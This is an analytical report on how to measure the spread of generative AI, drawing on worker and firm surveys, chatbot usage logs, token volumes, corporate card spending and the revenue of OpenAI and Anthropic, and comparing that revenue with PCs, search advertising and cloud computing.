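In March 2026 Ipsos asked 373 Americans who had used AI for work in the past week whether their employer provided or paid for it. A third used only an employer's service, half used only a personal subscription or no subscription, and 11 percent used both. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by five points.

These answers suggest a way to reconcile the surveys. If 44 percent of the workers who use AI have a tool from their employer, they make up about 18 percent of all workers (0.44 × 40.7), well below the 32 percent who work at firms that report AI. Another 20 percent of workers use only their own tools, whether or not their firm reports AI. The Census figures would then be a roughly accurate measure of the AI that firms provide, but would greatly understate how many people use AI.

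Germany shows the same pattern. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the German labour ministry, analysed about 9,400 employee interviews from the second half of 2024. It found that 64 percent of employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced their main tool. This third amounts to about 21 percent of all employees, while German firm surveys find that between 10 and 27 percent of firms have adopted AI. The 64 percent isn't comparable with the US rate, because it covers all AI, including translation and speech software.

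Employers may approve of AI tools they didn't provide, but neither survey shows whether they did. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Working with Denmark's statistical agency, they surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 in 11 occupations that chatbots can readily help with, such as accounting, teaching and software development. About 43 percent of employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 21 percent allowed it, and 6 percent prohibited it. The rest apparently had no clear policy, or none that the workers knew of.

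*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that workers whose employers banned chatbots used them at about a third of the baseline rate. If that baseline was the 47 percent usage rate among workers who weren't encouraged to use chatbots, about 16 percent of workers under a ban had used one anyway. They would be about 1 percent of all the workers surveyed. Use despite a ban therefore seems rare in Denmark, and use that is neither approved nor forbidden is probably much more common.

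### Figures from companies with something to sell

Most press figures on shadow AI come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports a survey that IBM paid for. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, and HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers one by the careers site Resume Now.

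| Reported by | Sponsor | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Epoch AI | 373 US workers who used AI for work in the past week | 50 percent used only personal or free access |
| Arntz and colleagues | German labour ministry | About 9,400 German employees | About two thirds of users' main tools did not come from the employer |
| IBM | IBM | US office workers | 22 percent relied only on the employer's tools |
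| HCAMag | Lenovo | 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 12 countries | Up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department |
| HCAMag | Resume Now | 1,020 employees | 76 percent used tools they had found themselves |

Estimates from the commercial surveys range from a third to more than three quarters, which reflects differences in their questions more than differences among workers. Using AI "without IT oversight" is not the same as using "personally sourced" AI, which would include a worker who has the company's licence but sometimes opens a free chatbot at home. The Lenovo figure is the lowest, perhaps because large organisations are the most likely to have bought their own tools.

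Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use unapproved AI tools in an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed US adults, described in MarketingProfs' *The Use of Unapproved AI Tools by Employees*. Some of these executives and managers presumably had the authority to approve the tools.

Account data don't depend on people's memory or candour. IT Brief New Zealand describes a study by the security company Harmonic Security, which examined AI conversations over seven weeks ending in April 2026. A language model classified the conversations as personal, business or ambiguous, and account data showed which kind of plan the employee was using. The method is sensible, but the company stands to benefit if employers worry about the results, the classification introduces errors, and the data probably exclude conversations on employees' own phones.

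### The "GenAI Divide" report

The most widely repeated claim about unsanctioned use comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) publicised the report's finding that workers at more than 90 percent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while far fewer of the companies had bought subscriptions.

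The 90 percent is a share of companies, not of workers, and a company can be counted even if very few of its employees are users. If each employee had an independent 10 percent chance of using a personal chatbot, a firm with 22 employees would have a 90 percent chance of having at least one user (1 - 0.9^22 = 0.90). The podcast host Rob Wiblin, one of the report's fiercest critics, describes the figure correctly in his main discussion, but his summary misstates it as over 90 percent of staff.

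The sample was also small. Wiblin found that the report was based on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, although the Fortune article that made it famous gave the figures as 150 and 350. Journalists could get the report only by filling in a form, so few had read it when they repeated its results.

The MIT report's more famous claim, that 95 percent of organisations got no return from generative AI, is even weaker. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) repeated it. According to Wiblin, 60 percent of the organisations had looked into custom AI tools, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put a tool into successful use. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and 80 percent of all the organisations never ran one. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 interviews, it amounts to two or three organisations.

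Kevin Werbach, quoted in Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), called on Project NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. The report's four authors were also developing or selling the kind of AI agent system they recommended as the remedy. The report has no measure of output that could support VentureBeat's conclusion from it that corporate metrics miss a hidden "productivity boom." Ipsos and the German researchers provide much better evidence than the report's 90 percent figure that many people use their own tools.

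### What employers can change

Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation whose employers had taken different approaches to AI. Their data show how much workers use AI when their employer does nothing about it, and how much more they use it when their employer acts.

| What the employer does | Ever used a chatbot at work, percent | Uses one daily, percent |
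|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 7 |
| Provides a chatbot only | 57 | no figure |
| Provides training only | 69 | no figure |
| Encourages use only | 76 | 18 |
| All three | 93 | 28 |

A survey of firms can easily miss use like the 41 percent in the first row. Most of this use is also light. About one in six of these users (7 / 41) used a chatbot daily, compared with three in ten (28 / 93) where the employer did all three.

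Employer encouragement, which costs almost nothing, is associated with more AI use than a company chatbot is. Software purchases are therefore an uncertain guide to how much employees use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that because chatbots are so cheap, the remaining obstacles are organisational. In their first survey, reported in *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers* (2024), they had already found that employers' restrictions and a perceived need for training held workers back.

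These findings don't come from an experiment, so keen users may have pushed their employers into encouraging them, or may just remember the encouragement better. Differences in memory are the smaller concern, because the results hold when the researchers rely on coworkers' accounts of the employer's policy. Encouraging firms aren't simply the large or successful ones, since a firm's size, age, productivity and other observable traits explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Unmeasured differences in management could still account for part of the gap between 41 and 76 percent, which is probably too large for encouragement to have caused all of it.

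### Earlier tools that employees brought in

Employees have adopted software without their IT departments before. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the founder of the online storage company Box, who sees "almost a one-to-one parallel" with the early 2010s, when office workers who disliked their employer's document software signed up for Box in a web browser and started using it with their teams. For the first couple of years, IT departments were often not involved. Levie has a reason to like the comparison, since his company grew this way, but he was also well placed to see it happen.

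Using a PC at work without approval was harder. Around 1980, some managers bought their own Apple II computers to run VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, but the machines cost more than a thousand dollars and sat on desks in plain view. A chatbot requires no budget or desk space. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a 70-year-old Home Depot employee in Florida who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour during his shift to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. He doesn't sound secretive about it, but a survey of his employer's software would not count his use.

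If AI follows the path of Box, employers should slowly adopt what their staff already use, and the share of firms that report using AI should catch up with the share of workers who use it. There were signs of this between November 2025 and the summer of 2026, when the share of firms rose from 17.3 to about 22 percent while the share of workers stayed at just over 40 percent. The workers' survey is noisy enough that the narrowing of the gap could be partly chance.

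### Ahead of the statistics, or shallow

Measured by the number of users, AI is spreading faster than official figures suggest. A researcher who took the Census rate as the share of the economy that AI had reached would miss many users and would mistake some later licence purchases for new adoption. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), based partly on a survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, argues that workers are ready while most organisations lag behind. Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI to those organisations, but the Danish results also suggest it.

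Widespread use of personal chatbot accounts at work may not count against the slow-diffusion claim, because Kapoor and Narayanan expect individuals to pick up tools quickly and organisations to change slowly. In the German survey, 45 percent of users whose employer had introduced their main AI tool used AI often or always, compared with 23 percent of other users. Those with employer-introduced tools also reported gains in speed, quality and quantity of work that were 0.4 to 0.5 points larger on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference in reported gains persisted between colleagues at the same workplace, so it doesn't only reflect better-run firms, but employers may introduce AI first where it helps most.

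Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that 76 percent of employed users with an employer's subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38 percent of those on free plans. Epoch AI points out that frequent users may have asked their employers to pay. In Germany, informal users are less likely to use AI often, but they are about two thirds of all users, so they still make up about half of frequent users.

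An employee with a private account can draft a letter faster, but can't properly connect the chatbot to the customer database or remove a step that another department insists on. In a survey by the software company Salesforce and the pollster YouGov, 76 percent of workers said their preferred AI tools lacked access to company data or the context of their work (Salesforce, *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*). Salesforce sells a remedy for this, so the exact number deserves little weight. Humlum and Vestergaard have a better measure of whether jobs are changing, the share of users who say chatbots have given them entirely new tasks. That share was about 8 percent where the employer had done nothing and about 17 percent where it had taken an active part.

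## Usage logs and token volumes

A survey of firms can miss an employee's personal chatbot account, but the company that runs the chatbot records every message. Its logs show what people ask, how often and at what hour, without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic (2026) found that people ask its Claude models for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

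A provider's logs cover only its own users, though. The provider seldom knows their jobs and can't tell what they did with an answer. It also counts accounts instead of people, so someone with two accounts appears twice.

### OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT conversations

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. The sample covered only consumer plans and excluded under-18s, logged-out users, deleted conversations and users who had opted out of sharing messages for training. Software removed personal details, then a language model sorted each message into categories. The model also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" means nothing by itself. No researcher read the messages, but the team checked the model's classifications against human judgments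 on a public set of chatbot conversations.

The model classified messages as work if they were likely to be part of someone's job. "Rewrite this HR complaint" counted as work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" did not, although a school nurse might ask that for work.

| ChatGPT messages per day | June 2024, millions | June 2025, millions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 | 716 | 3.4 times |
| Other | 238 | 1,911 | 8.0 times |
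| Total | 451 | 2,627 | 5.8 times |

The share of messages about work fell from 47 to 27 percent, even though their number more than tripled. The share also fell among people who had joined earlier, so new users were not the main reason for the decline.

In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Over the previous year, total messages had grown five- to sixfold and users about 3.5-fold, which implies messages per user rose by roughly 40 to 65 percent. Use grew within every group of users who signed up at the same time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do.

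Newer accounts show similar growth. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that six months after signing up, people were sending 50 percent more messages a day and had doubled the number of capabilities they had tried. The capability count is cumulative, so it cannot fall. The six-month figures also cover only the earliest accounts in the sample, those opened by about the end of November, because the data ended in May.

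Epoch AI's collection of ChatGPT histories from 5,000 Americans provides usage data from outside OpenAI. It includes only people who still used ChatGPT in 2026, so it leaves out anyone who had tried it and stopped.

### Why work's share is hard to follow

OpenAI now updates these statistics regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that over that period work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of messages and writing from 34.1 to 21.4 percent. The October 2026 release raised the sample from 300,000 to a million messages a month and revised the earlier figures. That revision may entirely explain why the release's 32.2 percent for work is higher than the 27 percent that Chatterji and colleagues found for June 2025, so the two figures don't show that work's share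 rose.

The data also exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so some of the decline may have come from work moving elsewhere. This probably happened with programming. Technical help fell from 12 to about 5 percent of messages in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had switched to coding tools outside ChatGPT. By December 2025 companies had more than 7 million ChatGPT Enterprise seats, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Report Shows Soaring Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025). The falling share of work in consumer chats is therefore weak evidence that people are losing interest in using AI at work.

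Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. They classed 49 percent as "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40 percent as "doing" (requesting a finished output) and 11 percent as "expressing" (neither). Among work messages, "doing" made up 56 percent. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. However, in about two thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they supplied, so "doing" often means help with one step of a task.

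### What people delegate to Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, measures delegation more directly. It counts a conversation as automation if the user gives Claude an instruction and then either leaves it to do the work or only sends back corrections. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user works with Claude on the task, asks it to check something or uses it to learn. On Claude's website the two are almost equally common, with augmentation at 52 percent in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its API delegate more. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77 percent of their uses as automation.

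The newest edition, from June 2026, also rates Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and factual answers score lowest. Apps, websites, games and presentations score highest, because there are many ways to make them and the user leaves most of the choices to Claude. Autonomy is quite different from automation. Anthropic gives "Translate this document" as an example of automation, yet translation involves very little autonomy. A high automation share can therefore consist largely of small, well-defined jobs.

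How much autonomy people give AI varies with the product as well as the task. Anthropic found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, than in ordinary conversations. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Among sessions that used the same class of model, the gap was still 0.26 points. But people who already want to hand over a whole article may choose the agent, so the product itself may not explain the whole gap.

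Claude's users are also unusual in how much they program. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, against 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations in earlier research. Agents also make tasks harder to count. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller API calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as separate tasks. Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

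### Too many chats about editing

Bick and colleagues compared their survey of workers' tasks with task data from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT chats fell under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which the O*NET database lists that task.

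Bick and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how O*NET defines tasks. Most definitions combine an activity with its purpose, such as drafting a legal document or writing up research. A request to tighten a paragraph usually doesn't show whether it came from a lawyer or a biologist, so a classifier gives it the generic label. As a result, the ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the chat data, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

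Some of that concentration may be real. A worker who asks for edits 20 times a day counts 20 times in the logs but once in the survey. The survey's lists of ten tasks can also miss minor chores. Still, frequent editing can't easily explain such a large mismatch. The criticism also affects research by economists who have used chat data to estimate which occupations AI is likely to affect.

It also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's findings. Chatterji and colleagues matched some users to their occupations and found that people in very different jobs used ChatGPT for much the same activities, with getting information and solving problems near the top in almost every occupation. That may be true, but a classifier that favours generic labels would produce the same pattern. Bick and colleagues suggest using chat data to study basic activities instead. The results match at that level, since writing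 was the most common use at work in both their earlier surveys and OpenAI's 2025 study. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced a dataset that sorts work chats into 165 activities, which are broader than the tasks in the survey but also come from O*NET.

### Token totals

AI companies also publish the number of tokens their models process. These totals include uses that chat samples leave out, such as a shop's customer-service software calling a model through an API. Google's monthly figures for 2025 come from CRN Asia's *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*, and its 2026 figure comes from PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The figures for Google's API come from Rijo and the investor Tunguz.

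| Period | All Google services, trillion tokens per month | Google's API, billion tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 980 | no figure |
| Third quarter of 2025 to October 2025 | more than 1,300 | 7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | no figure | more than 10 |
| May 2026 | more than 3,200 | no figure |
| October 2026 | no figure | nearly 32 |

The two columns use different units. Seven billion tokens a minute is about 300 trillion a month, so in autumn 2025 the API accounted for under a quarter of Google's total. Ten billion a minute is about 430 trillion a month, a figure Tunguz mislabels as "annualized." OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its own API in 2026.

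Google's total token volume grew more than 20-fold in the year to October 2025. Growth then slowed to about 2.5-fold over seven months, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, while the Gemini app's monthly users rose by only about 40 percent. API volume grew 4.6-fold in about a year.

A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so 3,200 trillion tokens a month would be nearly 10,000 words a day for every person on Earth. People can't read text on this scale, so much of the total must be input that models process or output they produce for other software.

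OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, publishes token counts for each model. These counts show how quickly developers change models better than they show how many people use AI. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moved to the newest one within two months. It took about five weeks for half of eligible iPhones to switch to a new version of Apple's operating system, and about five months for 70 percent to do so. Once a firm has built AI into its software, it can adopt an improved model almost immediately. This is an advantage over electric motors, but it doesn't help firms that have yet to connect their systems to a model.

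### Tokens per user

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that token volume across the company's systems had risen 50-fold since the previous November. The number of ChatGPT users had grown 2.5- to 3-fold, so Epoch AI calculated that tokens per user might have risen by up to 20 times (50 / 2.5). A 3-fold increase in users gives about 17 times.

Epoch AI noted that Altman didn't say whether he meant text going into the models, text coming out, or both, and that answers may have become longer. The 50-fold figure covers all of OpenAI's systems, while the user count covers only ChatGPT. If a bank built a customer-service bot on OpenAI's API, the bot's tokens would raise the average for ChatGPT users who had never dealt with the bank.

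Later data show that token use can grow much faster than human activity. In the year to late 2025, the average worker with a company ChatGPT account sent 30 percent more messages a week. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that, over the same period, API use of reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer, rose 320-fold per organisation. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only in September 2024, so the rise began from a very low base.

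Token use also varies widely between firms. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the top tenth of its business customers, ranked by output tokens per active user, with those in the middle. The top group used 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as the middle group in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. Token use at typical firms rose only 1.9- to 2.8-fold over a year, depending on the industry. Codex produced 64 percent of the output tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June, so a few firms running many agents can raise the average while most change much less. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, which defines leading firms differently, found that the number of messages explained only 36 percent of their lead.

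### One question, three token counts

Suppose an employee asks three systems why a sales forecast was wrong, and each gives the same 300-token answer. A simple chatbot reads the 100-token question and answers it. A reasoning model first writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning that the employee never sees. An agent has 20,000 tokens of company files to consult and takes ten steps, writing 500 tokens in each. The 500 tokens in the last step include the answer.

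At every step, the agent's model reads the question, the files and everything it has written so far. With n steps, q tokens in the question, F in the files and s written per step, the total is:

total tokens = n × (F + q) + s × n × (n + 1) / 2

Here that is 10 × 20,100 + 500 × 55 = 228,500.

| System | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total | Compared with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chatbot | 100 | 300 | 400 | 1 |
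| Reasoning model | 100 | 4,300 | 4,400 | 11 times |
| Agent | 223,500 | 5,000 | 228,500 | 571 times |

The numbers are invented, but they show how token use can rise several hundredfold while one user still asks one question and gets one answer. Providers can store text that a model has already processed and charge less for processing it again, so the cost rises by less than the token count. In practice, an agent's answer might be much better, and then some of the extra tokens would represent useful work, though we can't tell how much from the total alone.

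Agents at Anthropic already write more than staff can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

### Better units

Counting completed tasks would treat the three answers above as one task each, even though tasks vary in size. Anthropic's classifier labeled 93 percent of Claude conversations as producing some kind of output, but that includes both recipes and working apps. It would help to weight each task by the time a person would need to do it unaided. Anthropic already estimates such times, but the estimates are guesses made from transcripts, which often don't show whether anyone used the result. Forlini (2026) makes a similar complaint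 in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* about OpenAI's business data, which describe usage in detail but not the return on it.

Another option is to measure spending at constant quality:

real use = spending / price of a fixed standard of answer

If a firm's bill rises from $100 to $150 while the price of equally good answers halves, its real use has tripled (from $100 to $300 at the old price), regardless of its token count. This calculation requires a price index for answers of a given quality, which is hard to build because models keep gaining abilities that no earlier model had. It also leaves out free users, who are most of ChatGPT's audience.

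Valuing tokens at list prices is easier. Epoch AI did this for coding agents used by OpenAI researchers and found that the tokens' value was doubling roughly every month. List prices give more weight to tokens from expensive models, but they don't adjust for changes in quality. The researchers also work for the company that sells the tokens.

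## What households and firms pay, and developers' revenue

Spending is a stricter test of adoption than token counts, which rise when models write longer reasoning, or user counts, which include anyone who tries a free chatbot. Someone who pays $20 a month presumably values the service at $20 or more. But spending data miss people who may value it just as highly and find the free version good enough. Among firms, as Benaich points out, a payment doesn't even establish active use, since a company can buy subscriptions that its staff rarely open.

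### The Ramp AI Index

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-paying software, so it can see what its customers buy. Its AI Index counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays an AI supplier. Software identifies these payments by suppliers' names and the individual lines on receipts and bills. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the more than 85,000 US businesses in the sample paid for AI, up 12.1 percentage points in a year, although the rates for small and medium-sized firms had dipped during 2025. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian 2026), puts the October rate at 56.8 percent.

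These are shares of Ramp's customers, but FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the September figure as "more than half of all businesses". Ramp acknowledges in its methodology that its typical customer is larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than most US firms.

Business size can't be the main reason the index is so far above the Census Bureau's rate. Even among small businesses on Ramp, 50.0 percent paid for AI in September, twice the Census rate for all employers in November. Rates were also high outside technology, at 43.2 percent in construction and 33.0 percent in hotels and restaurants. Ramp blames the government's survey for the gap, and surveys of workers do suggest that the Census rate is too low. But a builder who manages expenses with Ramp's software is probably more likely than other builders to buy a chatbot subscription, so the index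 is likely too high for US businesses as a whole. It understates AI use among Ramp's own customers because it misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and AI features inside other software.

JPMorganChase's payment records show that newer small businesses start paying for AI sooner. In the 2025 cohort, 10 percent of firms had paid for an AI service within six months, while the 2019 cohort took more than six years to reach that level. ChatGPT subscriptions did not exist for much of that time, but even counting from 2023, the older firms took two or three years, several times as long as the 2025 cohort. The bank's measure is cumulative, so a firm that cancelled its subscription still counts as an adopter.

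In October, the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee, according to Kharazian, less than the price of a $20 subscription for each employee. The top 10% of paying firms spent a median of $801 per employee, and the top 1% about $10,200. Some firms in the top group presumably build products on AI models, so their bills grow with use by customers as well as employees.

The top group's figure is also unstable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put it at $7,205 for August, nearly 10 percent below July. After more transactions came in, Ramp raised the August figure to $8,568, above the July figure it had published.

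### Household subscriptions

CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* uses card data from PNC Bank to report that about 2 percent of US households pay for a generative AI subscription, up roughly 155 percent in a year. Bank of America Institute found that about 3 percent of the bank's customers paid in 2026, with a median payment of $20 in February. Households earning more than $125,000 and younger people account for the largest share of those paying.

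About 25 percent of consumers in PNC's data pay for streaming. PNC senior economist Brian LeBlanc told CBS News, "We are growing quite rapidly, but we are still nowhere near streaming." About 5 percent of households spend money on sports betting, according to *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026).

The streaming figure seems too low, because surveys usually find that a large majority of American households have a streaming service. Card data apparently miss many streaming and AI subscriptions, since a household may pay with another bank's card or through Apple's app store, where the payment goes to Apple. The ratio of about twelve to one between streaming and AI is probably more reliable than either percentage.

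ChatGPT's own numbers also suggest that the banks' figures are an undercount. DoNews reported that ChatGPT had over 100 million paying users worldwide in December 2026. If 15.7 percent of them were American, the US share of website visits that Epoch AI used, that would be about 16 million people, or one for every eight households. Some of the difference reflects growth since early 2026, and the 100 million may include seats that employers pay for.

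Even one household in eight is far fewer than the number that use chatbots. In the Pew survey of February 2026, 24 percent of adults used one every day. Most of them evidently use free versions or an employer's account. The comparison with streaming therefore shows how little households spend on chatbots, but not how much people value them.

If 3 percent of the roughly 133 million US households paid $20 a month for AI, they would spend about $1 billion a year. Bank of America's analysts expect that the US consumer market could reach $75 billion a year, which would require every household to spend $47 a month. So far, most of the growth in subscription spending by the bank's customers has come from entertainment rather than AI.

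### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

AI developers usually publicise annualized revenue, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic described its method when it filed to sell shares to the public, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*:

annualized revenue = 13 × (usage fees in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

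For a company growing this fast, annualized revenue is well above what it has earned in any actual year. The calculation also assumes that customers who pay by usage will keep using as much as they did in the last four weeks.

The table's OpenAI figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who gave them in January 2026. The later OpenAI figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The Anthropic figures come from the investment firm InterCapital up to May 2026 and from Ehsan after that.

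| Date | OpenAI, $ billion a year | Anthropic, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | 0.09 |
| End of 2024 | 6 | 1 |
| End of 2025 | more than 20 | 9 |
| May 2026 | no figure | 47 |
| End of September 2026 | about 50 | about 71 |
| October to November 2026 | about 50 | 81 |

The combined total roughly quadrupled in 2025 and rose about 4.5-fold in the first ten or eleven months of 2026, to $131 billion. Anthropic's accounts confirm the scale, with revenue of $17.0 billion from July to September 2026, more than twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. But its growth has slowed. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter, so revenue rose about 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters and 1.5-fold between the second and third. Anthropic warns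 in the filing that growth in its annualized revenue will slow, possibly sharply.

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, and reports of its revenue conflict. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. OpenAI's revenue for the whole third quarter was $10 billion, up nearly 50 percent from the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). An annual rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving about $2.1 billion each for July and August, less than the monthly average for the second quarter. An annual rate of $50 billion fits much better, since it implies $4.2 billion in September and $2.9 billion in each of the two months before. The $70 billion figure may include contracts that customers had signed but not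 yet begun to pay for.

Changes over a single month are even less reliable. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about 14 percent in October. Kharazian reports that Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's tokens rose 0.5 percent that month, but Ramp's weekly figures imply a 28 percent rise between late September and late October.

### Forecasts of revenue

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two had already reached $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 scoring of 18 months of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Later figures roughly agree, with the companies' combined third-quarter revenue at $27 billion, or $108 billion annualized.

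In *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion a year that month. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026, may prove too high. To reach it, the latest combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow by another 70 percent in a few weeks, unless other companies' revenue makes up the difference.

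When revenue quadruples every year, a forecast can be far off in dollars but only a few months off in time. Revenue ran at least five months ahead of the superforecasters' forecast, and at that pace it grows by a factor of 1.8 in five months. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd counts that forecast as correct. That result matters more for the slow-diffusion claim than the error in the revenue forecast does.

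### Compared with PCs, search advertising and cloud computing

Each earlier case below covers one or two leading sellers, as the figure for generative AI does. The revenues come from the companies' annual reports, except IBM's PC sales, for which $4 billion is a common estimate. The conversions to 2026 dollars use US consumer prices and are approximate.

| Case | Years since launch | Revenue, $ billion | In 2026 dollars | Relative to US GDP, percent |
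|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs: IBM and Apple, 1984 | 3 | 5.5 | 17 | 0.14 |
| Search advertising: Google, 2004 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 0.03 |
| Cloud computing: Amazon, 2014 | 8 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 0.03 |
| Generative AI: OpenAI and Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annualized | 4 | 108 | 108 | 0.34 |

As a share of GDP, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue is more than ten times what Google's was at the same age. Amazon's cloud business took about 17 years to reach revenue of 0.34 percent of GDP. Its revenue was $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together already take in nearly 60 percent as much.

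Generative AI's lead over PCs is much smaller, at about two and a half times, and the table probably exaggerates it by leaving out the many computers that Commodore, Tandy, Compaq and others sold in 1984, as well as spending on printers and software. The table also leaves out AI revenue at Google and other developers, which would widen the lead. The PC is the best precedent on this list for a general-purpose technology, and its early sales were broadly similar in scale relative to the economy of the time. Large productivity gains from computers didn't appear until the mid-1990s.

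### Where the money comes from

So far, developers' revenue comes from too few kinds of customers to be good evidence of diffusion. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, but Kharazian doubts that growth in customer support can match the earlier boom in coding.

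The number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in a year, about as fast as its revenue. That suggests its revenue grew mainly because it gained more large customers, not because each one pays more. Such customers are still very few compared with the millions of businesses that have employees.

AI firms also sell to one another. Suppose a law firm pays $100 to a startup for a contract-drafting tool, the startup pays Anthropic $60 for tokens, and Anthropic pays Amazon $40 for computing power. The three sellers together report $200 of revenue, but the law firm has bought only $100 of AI. Industry totals, such as the $177 billion of enterprise spending in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), are meaningful only if the analysts have removed these overlaps. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic.

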